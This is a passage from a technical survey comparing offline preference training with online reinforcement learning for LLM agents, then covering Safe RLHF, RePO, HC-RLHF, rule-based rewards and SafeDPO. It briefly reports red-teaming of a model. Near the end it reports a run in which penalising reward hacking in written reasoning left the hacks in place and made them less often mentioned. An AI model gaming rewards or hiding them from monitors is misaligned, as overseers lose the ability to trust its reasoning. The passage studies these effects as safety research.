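OffSeeker roughly matches the first WebSailor model at a quarter of its size. It is far behind the two newer 30B agents, so the claim that it competes with online-trained systems of that size holds only for the older ones. OffSeeker scores higher than WebExplorer, the agent closest to it in size, on three of the six benchmarks: GAIA, expert exam questions and WebWalkerQA, a test of navigating websites. WebExplorer scores higher on both versions of BrowseComp and on XBench-DeepSearch.

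OffSeeker had most of its ability before DPO, which added 1.0 to 3.9 points on each benchmark. GAIA's text-only subset has 103 questions, so the 3.9-point gain there amounts to four questions. In a separate test of context length, OffSeeker scored 56.3 on GAIA and 30.0 on the Chinese BrowseComp. Unless the settings differed, its scores vary between tests by more than DPO improved them.

Online reinforcement learning has sometimes added much more. It raised WebSailor-V2's score from 28.3 with fine-tuning alone to 44.1 on the Chinese BrowseComp, and from 66.0 to 74.1 on GAIA. But DeepDive's score on the Chinese BrowseComp fell from 15.7 to 15.1. These agents differ in their base models and data, so we can't infer from their scores how much online training would have added to OffSeeker.

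Zhou and colleagues ran GRPO on a fine-tuned 8B model only to measure the cost, and their results table does not include the GRPO-trained model. Fifty updates, with eight runs for each of 128 tasks, used about $350 of searches. Each update took 20 to 30 minutes on 64 GPUs, for a total of roughly 1,070 to 1,600 GPU-hours. At the $2 per GPU-hour that Ai2 uses for its estimates, the hardware would cost $2,100 to $3,200, well above the search fees.

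OffSeeker's fee of zero also leaves out the searches that produced its data. At the paper's price of $1 per thousand searches, the searches for the 33,000 runs kept for fine-tuning would have cost up to about $370, not counting discarded runs, the runs for DPO and the proprietary models' fees. But a team pays for stored runs only once, and Zhou and colleagues have released theirs, so other groups can train on them without paying for any searches.

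### Online and offline training on the same tasks

Training the same model on the same tasks with both methods gives a fairer comparison. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this at Meta in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, using two Llama models and one Qwen model, all between 3 and 8 billion parameters. The tasks came from three benchmarks. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agent must buy a product that fits a description. ALFWorld has household tasks in a text world, and WebArena has working copies of sites such as a forum and a software repository. The table gives success rates averaged over the three models.

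| | Steps of real data | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 20,000 | 33.3% | 67.2% | 6.3% |
| DPO | 40,000 | 33.9% | 62.8% | 5.0% |
| GRPO | 80,000 | 64.4% | 72.0% | 6.5% |
| PPO | 80,000 | 64.1% | 67.0% | 6.3% |

On WebShop, online training nearly doubled DPO's success rate for all three models. The ALFWorld results were less consistent. PPO beat DPO by 20 points with the Qwen model but trailed it by 16 with the smallest Llama. No method worked well on WebArena, and GRPO and DPO differed by two or three tasks out of only 165 in the test set.

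The choice of method alone doesn't explain the whole gap between online training and DPO. Online training used twice as much data, and Chen and colleagues don't describe how they made the DPO pairs. Their DPO model did no better on average than plain fine-tuning, but DPO did improve on fine-tuning in OffSeeker, so better pairs might have narrowed the gap.

In an experiment at Apple, DPO performed about as well as GRPO when trained on the current policy's own runs, but worse than a form of PPO. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps that an agent operates by writing Python. A multi-turn version of DPO completed 59.0% of tasks, and GRPO completed 58.0% or 59.0%, depending on the version. The paper's own method, LOOP, completed 71.3%. LOOP is a form of PPO that has no value network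 and compares each run with the average of the other runs on the same task.

On AppWorld, DPO's pairwise loss did as well as GRPO when both learned from fresh runs, which agrees with Meta's results on maths and chat. The 12-point gap between LOOP and GRPO is larger than any difference between GRPO and DPO, so the details of a reinforcement learning method can matter more than the choice between reinforcement learning and DPO.

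AppWorld also offers a rough parallel to OffSeeker. In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B with online reinforcement learning, and the resulting agent completed 83.2% of the standard test tasks on average over four runs. They also list ESAT, an agent built from the same model, which averaged 75.2%. Its makers fine-tuned it on a stronger model's runs with simulated app responses and never ran AppWorld during training. The two agents used different software around the model, but most of the ability evidently did not require online training.

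### Small errors over many steps

Suppose an agent has a 98% chance at each step of staying in situations like those in its training data. The chance that it stays in them for all 30 steps of a run is 0.98³⁰, or 55%. If it can't return once it leaves, it spends an average of 7.7 of the 30 steps in unfamiliar situations. In a run of 60 steps the average is 25.6, more than three times as many, because an early mistake affects every step after it.

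Now suppose that an agent that has left familiar ground has a 20% chance of getting back at each step. After 30 steps, it's on familiar ground 91% of the time instead of 55%. Learning to recover helps far more here than a small improvement in reliability. To reach 91% without recovery, the agent would need to be 99.7% reliable at each step.

Zhao and colleagues distinguish how often a policy reaches a useful state from how likely it is to act well once there. This example combines the two. A policy can learn good actions from fixed data only for the states the data contain, but it reaches other states as it changes.

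OffSeeker's filters widen the gap. They discard any fine-tuning run in which a tool returns an error or nothing, on the grounds that such failures come from the network and not the agent. The model therefore gets no demonstrations of what to do after a failed search. The DPO pairs may partly make up for this because they come from the model's own runs, but they cover only mistakes the model made before DPO. The agent trained with LOOP, by contrast, learned to recover from failed calls because it kept meeting them during training.

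### What a random environment does to DPO's derivation

DPO can compare whole trajectories as long as both start from the same prompt. Let h_t be everything the agent has seen before step t, a_t its action and e_t the environment's reply. The probability of a trajectory is the product, over all steps, of

π(a_t | h_t) · P(e_t | h_t, a_t)

The second factor belongs to the environment and is the same for the policy and the reference model, so it cancels in the implicit reward:

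β log( π(trajectory) / π_ref(trajectory) ) = β · sum over t of log( π(a_t | h_t) / π_ref(a_t | h_t) )

A developer can compute this without knowing how the environment works. The sum should cover only tokens the agent generated, because the policy does not generate the text of a web page. The same applies to reinforcement learning. Search-R1, an agent described in the survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025), masks retrieved text to keep its training stable.

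The problem comes from the formula for the optimal policy, which multiplies each trajectory's reference probability by exp(reward / β). The formula still works if the environment always returns the same result for the same action, because each sequence of actions then has one fixed outcome, and choosing a sequence is like choosing a single long response. AppWorld behaves this way once a task's starting state is fixed, as the LOOP paper points out. On the live web, the same search may return different results or fail. The formula then gives extra probability to trajectories with lucky results, which the policy can't control.

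In a simple example, an agent chooses between two searches. Search A leads to a report that scores 1 in 55% of runs and 0 in the rest. Search B always leads to a report that scores 0.6, so B is better on average. The reference model picks each search half the time, and β is 0.1.

| | How often the agent chooses A |
|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% |
| Best policy for the shared objective | 38% |
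| DPO's formula applied to whole trajectories | 97% |
| DPO trained on pairs where the higher score wins | 88% |

The formula multiplies the probability of a lucky A run by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and that of a B run by e⁶, or about 400, as if the agent could choose to be lucky. Training on pairs leads to a similar mistake for a simpler reason. A beats B in 55% of comparisons, so DPO learns an implicit reward gap of log(0.55 / 0.45), about 0.2, in favour of A. Dividing this gap by β makes A about seven times as likely as B.

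The labels cause part of the problem. If they were as noisy as the Bradley-Terry model predicts for these scores, DPO would choose A 39% of the time, which is almost the right answer. But OffSeeker always labels the higher-scoring run in each pair as the winner. PPO's updates average over the rewards themselves, so with enough runs they would move the agent towards B.

### Giving credit to single steps

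Comparing whole trajectories also assigns credit poorly to individual actions. If a rejected run contains ten sensible searches and one fatal mistake, DPO lowers the probability of all eleven actions. It also raises the probability of every wasted search in the preferred run. These errors tend to cancel over many pairs, because sensible searches appear in good runs too, but longer runs require more pairs. GRPO has the same weakness, since it gives every token in a run the same advantage.

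One solution is to compare single actions that follow the same history. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a task where an agent writes a Python function for a simulated person. The agent starts with a vague description and has ten rounds to ask questions. The person, played by a larger language model, can see the correct code. The agent succeeds only if its function passes ten hidden tests.

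The method, also called SWEET-RL, has two stages. The first stage trains a critic, a model that scores each turn. The critic is trained on pairs of whole conversations, one more successful than the other, to give turn scores that add up to a higher total for the more successful one. During training it can see the correct code, which the agent can't, so it can tell whether the agent's question is about something that matters. In the second stage, the agent writes 16 candidate replies at each point in the stored conversations. The critic ranks them, and ordinary DPO trains the agent to prefer a reply from the top half to one from the bottom half.

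| Training | Success, Llama-3.1-8B | Success, Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 35.0% |
| Fine-tuning on successful runs | 28.2% | 31.9% |
| DPO on whole conversations | 34.4% | 41.8% |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4% | 45.6% |

With SWEET-RL, the 8B model matched GPT-4o's 40.4%. The 8B model wrote all the conversations. Imitating them made the 70B model worse, but DPO improved it, as the delta learning results would predict.

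The gain depended on giving the critic access to the correct code. Without that access, the 8B model's success rate fell to 31.2%, below DPO on whole conversations. The critic also needed enough data. With 3,000 conversations, SWEET-RL did worse than DPO. Step-level credit therefore helps only if individual steps can be judged well, and an open-ended research question may have no correct answer to give the critic.

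SWEET-RL falls between offline and online training. The current policy generates the replies it compares, but the earlier turns come from stored conversations, so the agent never sees how the conversation would continue after its new replies. The paper doesn't test PPO because practising with real people would cost too much, and the experiment can't show whether online training would have done better.

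Tree search produces step-level preference pairs without a critic. The agent tries several actions from the same point and continues each one to the end several times. The action that succeeds more often is preferred. Averaging over continuations also reduces the effect of luck in the environment's replies. But testing two actions at ten points, with four continuations each, takes 80 partial runs per task, and the environment must be able to return to each of the ten points. On AppWorld, DPO with tree search reached 57.0%, slightly less than the multi-turn version of DPO.

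Step-level labels can also come from the agent's own repetition, without a judge or a known answer. *DeLoop* (2026) defines a looping action as one that repeats an earlier call and gets back the same observation. It trains the agent to prefer a later action that breaks the loop. The trained agents still checked again when something might have changed, but rarely repeated a call whose answer they already had. KTO, which doesn't need paired examples, also worked on these labels and cut the looping rate to 12.6%. However, the method can correct only looping, not other mistakes.

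### When success is too rare to learn from

On-policy training avoids the mismatch between stored runs and the current policy, but it needs the policy to succeed sometimes. If a task succeeds in 1% of runs, a group of eight runs has at least one success only 7.7% of the time. In the other 92.3% of groups, every run gets the same reward, so GRPO gets no learning signal.

Pu and colleagues give the general formula. For a success rate p and a group of n runs, the chance that a group contains both a success and a failure is

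1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Success rate | 8 runs | 32 runs | 160 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 28% | 80% |
| 5% | 34% | 81% | Nearly 100% |
| 50% | 99% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

A small group also gives a noisy signal when it contains a success. If one run in eight succeeds, GRPO gives it an advantage of √7 (about 2.6) and each failure about −0.4. A run that succeeded by luck despite poor searches would then dominate the update.

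The simplest remedy is more runs per task. Pu and colleagues used 32 on AppWorld, where the training set has only 90 tasks. Training with eight runs per task instead lowered the final score by 16.4 points, though it also cut the total number of runs to a quarter. Dropping the hardest tasks lowered the score by 6.0 points, whereas the LOOP researchers had excluded those tasks as harmful. With enough runs per task, the hardest tasks kept providing a useful signal after the policy had mastered the easier ones. Each result comes from a single training run.

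Pu and colleagues argue that their agent learned to do things its starting model couldn't. It completed 86.9% of tasks on the first attempt, while the starting model completed 58.9% in at least one of four attempts. That is a larger change than *DeepSeekMath* found for mathematics, but the starting model may have been able to do many of the tasks it failed four times. A model that succeeds at a task on 5% of attempts has an 81% chance of failing four in a row.

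Partial credit gives failed runs different scores, so the agent can still learn from a group with no successes. But it may learn to collect partial credit without completing the task. When Pu and colleagues rewarded the share of tests passed, the final score fell by 1.8 points, but their groups were already large, so partial credit had little to add. OffSeeker's judge could also rank two failed runs, and its fine-tuning data included successes from stronger models that the 8B model might almost never have produced itself.

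#### Exploration bonuses

Another approach rewards the agent for trying something new. In classical reinforcement learning, the bonus for visiting a state is often inversely proportional to the square root of the number of visits, so the hundredth visit earns a tenth of the bonus for the first. Nearly every web page and interaction history is new to a language model agent, so the method has to count similar states as one. If it groups them poorly, the agent can earn the bonus by opening random pages.

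Exploratory Preference Optimization adds an exploration bonus to online DPO that lowers the probability of responses the reference model would write. This moves the policy towards responses that nobody has compared yet. Its theory assumes that the environment's replies are not random.

Keeping the policy from narrowing is sometimes enough. Pu and colleagues used no bonus, only a weak KL penalty. Without the penalty, the policy's entropy collapsed after about 70 of 90 updates and its score on development tasks stopped at 81.6%. With the penalty, entropy stayed more than five times as high and the score reached 87.3%.

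#### Curricula and starting from offline data

A curriculum gives the agent tasks it can sometimes complete. Chen and colleagues choose tasks by the variance of their rewards. When a run can only succeed or fail, this variance is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, and it is highest when half the runs succeed. A language model then writes harder variations of those tasks. Removing this step lowered success on WebShop from 63.9% to 57.3%.

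A reverse curriculum keeps the task but starts the agent near the end of a successful run. If a task has 20 steps and the agent gets each right 80% of the time, it succeeds in 1.2% of full attempts. Starting with five steps left, it succeeds in 33%, and almost every group of eight attempts includes both successes and failures, which gives a training signal. Training moves the starting point earlier as the agent improves. The method needs at least one successful run, which often has to come from a person or a stronger model.

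Fine-tuning on stored runs raises the success rate directly. If the rate on a task rises from 1% to 10%, the chance that a group of eight is useful rises from 8% to 57%. Several of OffSeeker's competitors, including WebExplorer and DeepDive, combine offline training with online reinforcement learning in this way. A dataset like OffSeeker's can therefore also prepare a model for online training.

### What makes online agents hard to train

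Reinforcement learning needs thousands of runs, which many environments can't complete quickly. Chen and colleagues could operate only four WebArena servers, so they were limited to four runs at a time. They also had to restart the servers by hand after each pass through the tasks, because one run's changes could affect the next. Pu and colleagues' training on AppWorld took about 259,000 runs. The same number of runs on the live web would cost about $3,900 in search fees, at OffSeeker's estimate of 15 searches per run. Asynchronous training keeps GPUs busy while slow runs finish, but it doesn't shorten the time websites take to respond.

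The environment can also cause failures that are not the agent's fault. In the OffSeeker team's GRPO trial, a run longer than ten minutes counted as a failure, even if a slow website had caused the delay. Bursts of searches from many parallel runs also risked exceeding the search provider's limits. Pu and colleagues removed runs ended by a server fault, but counted a run as failed if the agent's own code caused the crash.

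An agent that learns by trial and error on a real website may delete an item or place an order, and most sites have no way to restore their earlier state. OffSeeker largely avoids this problem because its web tools only search and read. For an agent that can change a website, training on stored runs avoids new mistakes during training, although the agent may still make them when people use it.

Chen and colleagues address these problems by replacing the environment with a language model, trained on stored runs, that predicts the result of each action. Agents trained with GRPO entirely in this simulation averaged 63.8% on WebShop, about the same as agents trained with GRPO for 80,000 steps in the real environment. Adding 5,000 real steps afterwards raised the average to 72.5%. On WebArena, training in the simulation reached 11.7%, against 6.5% for training in the real environment with four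 servers. The paper's text mentions success rates above 30% on WebArena, but the highest in its results table is 14.5%. A simulation may also predict an action's result incorrectly, and an agent trained in it may learn to depend on the error.

Even an automatic checker can make mistakes. Chen and colleagues found that WebArena's checker scored some tasks incorrectly, and they kept those runs in the training data. Such errors do the most damage on hard tasks, where real successes are rare. If an agent succeeds in 1% of runs and the checker wrongly accepts 2% of failures, about two-thirds of the rewarded runs are failures, which online training then reinforces. In the SWEET-RL experiments, a Llama model used as a judge often gave more weight to a reply's length and format than to whether it helped with the task.

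OffSeeker's preference pairs also depend on a language model's judgement, so DPO can learn the same biases, though offline training gives the policy less chance to exploit them.

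## Safe RLHF and limits on harm enforced during reinforcement learning

When a single reward covers both helpfulness and harm, a response can make up for being harmful by being helpful enough. How much helpfulness that takes depends on the people or models that made the labels, and a developer can't set it directly. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), from Peking University, separated the two by training one network to score helpfulness and another to score harm. It then used PPO to maximise helpfulness while keeping harm within a limit. The Tsinghua comparison of PPO and DPO used this project's data, but not its limit on harm.

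### Separate labels and the cost model

Annotators first marked each response as safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech, financial crime and self-harm. They then ranked the responses to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If the prompt asks how to become a serial killer, a full, well-organised answer ranks higher for helpfulness, and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness.

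When annotators give a single overall ranking, each has to decide for themselves how much harm to allow in a helpful answer. In one test, annotators agreed with one another 61.7% of the time on overall rankings, compared with 69.0% when they ranked helpfulness separately and 66.5% when they ranked safety separately.

The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings in the usual way. The cost model learns from both the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. For a pair in which y₁ is the more harmful response, its loss is

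−log σ( C(x, y₁) − C(x, y₂) ) − log σ( s₁ · C(x, y₁) ) − log σ( s₂ · C(x, y₂) )

where C is the cost and s is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the ordinary pairwise loss, which gives the more harmful response a higher cost. On its own it would leave the position of zero undefined, because it depends only on differences. The other two terms make zero the border between safe and unsafe. An unsafe response with a cost of 2 adds 0.13 to the loss, but one with a cost of −2 adds 2.13. Dai and colleagues interpret these terms as comparisons with an imaginary response that lies exactly on the border.

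Training improved harmlessness much less when the cost came from a plain safety classifier instead of a cost model trained with rankings. The rankings evidently help by showing which of two unsafe responses is worse. The cost models from the three rounds of training gave the correct sign to between 84.5% and 95.6% of test responses, so any limit on cost applies to an imperfect estimate of harm.

### From a hard constraint to an average

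Dai and colleagues first write down the goal as a hard constraint:

maximise the average reward, subject to C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every response y from the policy

Safe RLHF did not train with the constraint that every possible response be safe, because reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee this. Training samples only a tiny fraction of the texts a policy could write. Since a language model gives every text some probability, a single text with a positive cost would break the constraint.

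They replaced it with an expected-cost constraint:

maximise the average reward, subject to average cost ≤ L

L is the limit, which was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. This version is tractable because cost, like reward, is now an average over the policy's responses, so a trainer can estimate both from the same batch.

The standard way to solve such a problem is the Lagrangian method, which turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight, the Lagrange multiplier λ. One round of updates goes as follows.

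1. The policy responds to a batch of prompts, and the reward and cost models score the responses.
2. The trainer updates a running average of the cost.
3. PPO adjusts the policy to increase (reward − λ · cost) / (1 + λ). Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the updates from growing as λ grows.
4. The trainer adjusts the multiplier by the rule ln λ_new = ln λ + α · λ · (average cost − L), where α sets the speed.

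λ rises when the average cost is above the limit, because the bracket in step 4 is then positive, and falls when the average cost is below it. The table shows an example with α at 0.04, the value used in the second and third rounds. The average cost is 2 above the limit for nine updates and then 2 below it for six.

| | λ | Share of the policy update that goes to reducing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 50% |
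| After 3 updates above the limit | 1.30 | 56% |
| After 6 | 1.84 | 65% |
| After 9 | 3.09 | 76% |
| After 3 updates below the limit | 1.70 | 63% |
| After 6 | 1.18 | 54% |

The increase in λ accelerates because the rule multiplies each change by λ. If the policy stays too harmful, its updates soon focus mostly on reducing harm. Once it is safe enough on average, helpfulness regains its weight.

Safe RLHF adds a cost model and a second value network to PPO's usual four networks, so it holds six in memory.

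### What the multiplier buys

For a fixed λ, the best policy has the same form as π_opt in the derivation of DPO, with reward − λ · cost in place of the reward. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that the average cost of this policy never rises as λ rises. It describes λ as a shadow price for harm, a term from economics for how much the objective worsens when a limit is tightened slightly.

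Subtracting λ times the cost from the reward penalises unsafe answers but does not prohibit them. Suppose an unsafe answer earns 6 points more reward than a safe one and has a cost 5 points higher, the reference model gives both the same probability, and β is 0.1. With λ at 1, the unsafe answer is still 1 point ahead, and the best policy gives it almost every time. At 1.2, the two are equally likely. At 1.3, the unsafe answer comes up about 0.7% of the time. Because one value of λ applies to all prompts, a penalty that is high enough for most of them can be too low for a prompt where the harmful answer is unusually helpful.

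Dai and colleagues tested the moving multiplier against seven fixed weights on the cost: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 compared each trained model's responses with those of the starting model. Weights of 0.5 and below sacrificed harmlessness for helpfulness, and weights of 5 and above did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but improved the model less than Safe RLHF did.

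In theory, though, a fixed weight should be able to match the multiplier. If λ settles at some value, the policy that is best under the constraint is also best for a fixed weight of that value. The seven weights tested included none between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 5, so a finer search might have found an equally good one. The multiplier's clearest advantage is that it replaces such a search with a single run. Changing the balance during training might also help PPO reach a better policy, but the comparison can't show whether the multiplier did better for that reason or because the fixed weights were poorly chosen.

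### Three rounds of training

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, and trained it three times to produce Beaver-v1, v2 and v3. Human annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca's responses on the evaluation set to be harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's.

Helpfulness also improved. In human evaluations, Beaver-v3's Elo score was 364 points higher than Alpaca's for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, those leads correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons. When GPT-4 was the judge, the leads were 245 points for helpfulness and 268 for harmlessness.

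In each round, the latest model wrote three to six new responses to each prompt, annotators labelled them, and the researchers trained new reward and cost models as well as running PPO again. Before the second and third rounds, the researchers also attacked the latest model themselves (red-teaming) and added the prompts that worked. Some attacks used role-play, and others specified a particular output format. In one, the researchers asked for a Python program that would use race to decide whether someone was a good government official, which Beaver-v1 wrote but Beaver-v3 refused to write.

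The fall to 2.45% therefore reflects new prompts, new labels and better-matched scorers as well as the constraint. The evaluation set also included 10% of the prompts from each red-teaming phase, so part of it closely resembled the training prompts. No comparison model went through the same three rounds without the constraint.

To isolate part of the method, the researchers had annotators relabel the first round's responses with a single overall preference, then trained a model on those labels with ordinary PPO. Helpfulness rose clearly, but harmlessness rose much less than with Safe RLHF. This supports separating the two goals, although the experiment changed the labels and the training method together. In the Tsinghua experiments, PPO and iterative DPO both produced over 99% safe responses on this project's data with no explicit limit, so a limit isn't the only way to make harmful responses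 rare. But a limit gives developers a setting they can adjust without relabelling the data.

All these tests used single questions and answers. An agent can do harm through a series of steps that each look harmless, and the experiments don't show how well a cost model would score such a series.

### What an average can hide

If 99 responses have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of +50, the average is −0.49, which satisfies a limit of 0. Lowering the limit to −3 makes the policy safer on average but still allows the harmful response, since 99 responses at −4 and one at +50 average −3.46. A policy can meet the limit by making its safe responses safer, for example by refusing more firmly, while still giving the harmful one.

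Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this safety compensation in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. They demonstrated it with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half its responses were unsafe. Further training with an expected-cost constraint did not reduce the share of unsafe responses, because the model already satisfied the constraint.

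Their method, RePO, replaces the cost in the penalty with max(C, 0). Safe responses then add nothing to the penalty, however low their cost, so they can't offset unsafe ones. In the example of 100 responses, the average of max(C, 0) is 0.5, which exceeds a limit of 0. The policy update uses only helpfulness for safe responses, and also subtracts λ times the cost for unsafe ones. The multiplier λ rises whenever a batch contains an unsafe response and never falls, though the researchers cap it to keep training under control.

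The table shows their results. The first two columns use a cost model from the Safe RLHF project. SACPO is a variant of DPO that trains for helpfulness and safety one after the other.

| | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% | – |
| + Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| + SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% | −0.19 |
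| + RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% | – |
| + Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
| + SACPO | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% | +2.90 |
| + RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

The Safe RLHF rows show that a trained model can have a low average cost and still produce many unsafe responses. The Llama model's average cost was almost 7 points below zero, yet the same cost model scored 23% of its responses as unsafe. RePO reduced this to 8.5% without lowering helpfulness.

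GPT-4 rated far fewer responses as safe than the cost model did, partly because it mostly judged responses to prompts from other datasets. Over-optimisation may also have contributed, because RePO trained the policy against the same cost model that scored it. GPT-4 still ranked RePO first for both starting models. It rated SACPO as safer than Safe RLHF on Alpaca but much less safe on Llama, so these results give no general ranking of DPO and reinforcement learning.

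Peng and colleagues prove that their objective is equivalent to the hard constraint, but their proof assumes that the penalty weight λ can grow without bound. If λ is capped, the reward for a harmful response can still outweigh the penalty. Training also penalises only responses that appear in a batch, so a harmful response with a probability of 1 in 10,000 is penalised only about once in 10,000 rollouts.

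### A cost model trained on absolute labels

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, blame the cost model for part of the problem. In their examples, the Safe RLHF cost model scored a refusal as unsafe when it contained words such as "dangerous" and "unethical". They also argue that the model's ranking data outweighs its safety labels. Five responses to one prompt make ten pairs to rank but have only five labels, and the imbalance grows with the number of responses.

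That count does not match the published loss, which includes the labels of both responses in every pair and so always has two label terms for every ranking term. With five responses, for example, each label appears four times. The sensitivity to particular words is a more serious objection, because a policy could lower its measured cost by avoiding those words.

Their own cost model is trained only on safe or unsafe labels and outputs a score between 0 and 1. It matched human safety judgements about 92% of the time. Any content that could help someone do harm is labelled unsafe, whatever the user's apparent purpose, so a policy trained on these labels may refuse some legitimate questions.

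The training objective uses a fixed penalty:

average reward − λ · max( average cost − limit, 0 )

The penalty is zero when the average is within the limit, and λ is fixed. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the best policy under this objective exceeds the limit by at most R/λ. With rewards of up to 10, λ must be 100 to guarantee an excess of at most 0.1. Pandit and colleagues used a moderate λ and did not calculate R, so the bound gives little information about the models they trained.

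Although the formula resembles RePO's, it takes the maximum after averaging, so safe responses can still offset unsafe ones. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that the method enforces safety in expectation and not for each response. The bounded cost model limits this offsetting by keeping every score between 0 and 1. If the limit on the average is 0.05, at most one response in ten can score above 0.5, because more than that would break the limit even if all the others scored 0. But the upper bound also means that a catastrophic response counts for no more than any other unsafe one.

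Human evaluators preferred the resulting model to those produced by existing methods in about 60% of comparisons, on both ordinary prompts and attempts to bypass its safety training.

### Testing a candidate before release

Satisfying a limit during training doesn't guarantee that a policy will satisfy it on new prompts. HC-RLHF, from Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, adds a statistical test. The developer sets some prompts aside, trains a candidate policy on the rest, and then measures the cost of its responses to the unseen prompts. The test calculates an upper bound on the true average:

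upper bound = sample average + t · s / √m

Here m is the number of responses, s is the standard deviation of their costs, and t comes from Student's t-distribution. If the allowed chance of error δ is 10%, t is about 1.28 for a large sample. If the bound is within the limit, the method returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can keep the old model or collect more data. To make the candidate more likely to pass, training uses a pessimistic version of the constraint, which adds a margin to the average cost.

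In the example of 99 responses at −1 and one at +50, the standard deviation is 5.1, so with 100 responses the upper bound is about +0.17 and the candidate fails the test. With 4,000 responses in the same proportions, the bound is about −0.39 and the candidate passes, even though 40 of the responses are severely harmful. More data makes the estimate of the average more certain, but the average alone still doesn't show that some responses are severely harmful.

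HC-RLHF guarantees that the probability of returning a policy whose true average cost exceeds the limit is at most δ. This guarantee assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts, which fails when people invent new attacks. The cost model is also a weakness, because HC-RLHF trains it on rankings alone, without the safe and unsafe labels that set the zero point in Safe RLHF. An average cost below zero therefore has no definite meaning in terms of harm.

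In 30 trials with δ at 10%, HC-RLHF never returned a policy that broke the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, there would be about a 4% chance of 30 successes in a row, so the result supports the guarantee. However, every candidate passed its test, so the trials didn't show whether the method would reject a bad one. GPT-4 also compared responses to 100 unseen prompts, and rated HC-RLHF's response more harmless than Safe RLHF's on 46 prompts and less harmless on 29.

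The test needs only a finished model, unseen prompts and a cost model, so a developer could apply it equally well to a model trained with DPO. Reinforcement learning adds the pessimistic constraint during training. A team using DPO could instead train several candidates and test each one, but it would need a smaller δ for each test. With five unsafe candidates and a δ of 10%, the chance that at least one passes by mistake can be as high as 50%.

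A developer could also count harmful responses instead of averaging costs. If none of 4,000 test responses is harmful, the true rate is below 0.075% with 95% confidence. That still allows up to 750 harmful responses per million, and no finite test can show that the rate is zero.

A limit on harm can be enforced without training. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues leave the model's weights unchanged, generate several responses to each prompt, and choose the one with the highest reward − λ · cost. They set λ beforehand using a small set of prompts. This also limits only the average cost, but it works with any model, including one trained with DPO. Its results came close to those of methods that fine-tune the model, but it has to generate several responses every time someone uses the model. SafeDPO, by contrast, builds the constraint into training on preference pairs.

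### Rules written as rewards

A cost model has to learn what counts as harmful from thousands of labels. OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) starts instead from a written policy on how the model should respond to each kind of request. One simplified rule, for requests the model should refuse outright, scores responses from 1 to 7. A short apology with a statement that the model can't help scores 7. Each undesirable feature, such as judgemental language, lowers the score by one point, and any disallowed content reduces it to 1.

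To turn such rules into a reward, the researchers break them into simple statements about a response, such as "the response contains an apology". A language model checks which statements are true. A small model fitted to how the rules rank responses then converts these judgements into a safety reward, which the trainer adds to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness.

Changing a rule requires no new human comparisons, as with Ai2's automatic checks. If the company decides that refusals should no longer include an apology, it can edit the rule, refit the small model and retrain the policy.

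The rules set priorities but do not enforce a hard constraint. For example, a disallowed answer might score 6 points lower than a good refusal under the rules but 4 points higher for helpfulness. If the rules have a weight of 0.5, the 6-point penalty shrinks to 3, and the disallowed answer still scores one point higher overall. The refusal scores higher only if the weight exceeds two-thirds. A developer could also use the same rules to label preference pairs for DPO, so specifying safe behaviour this way doesn't require reinforcement learning.

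Every method here also depends on what the scorer can observe, and a penalty may remove the visible signs of bad conduct without removing the conduct itself. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which a penalty for reward hacking, or gaming the measured reward, also applied to the model's written reasoning. Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, hacks were mentioned about as often as before.

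## SafeDPO and limits on harm written into the preference data

Safe RLHF replaced its original hard constraint, that every response must be safe, with a limit on average cost. *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) returned to the hard constraint and showed that it has an exact solution of the same form as DPO's. A developer can aim for this solution by changing which response in each preference pair counts as the better one. Training is otherwise ordinary offline DPO, with no reward model, cost model or newly generated responses.

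### From a constraint to a rule for editing pairs

The derivation keeps the helpfulness reward r for safe responses and gives every unsafe response a reward of minus infinity:

r_c(x, y) = r(x, y) if y is safe, and −∞ if y is unsafe

With this reward, the best policy for the shared objective is

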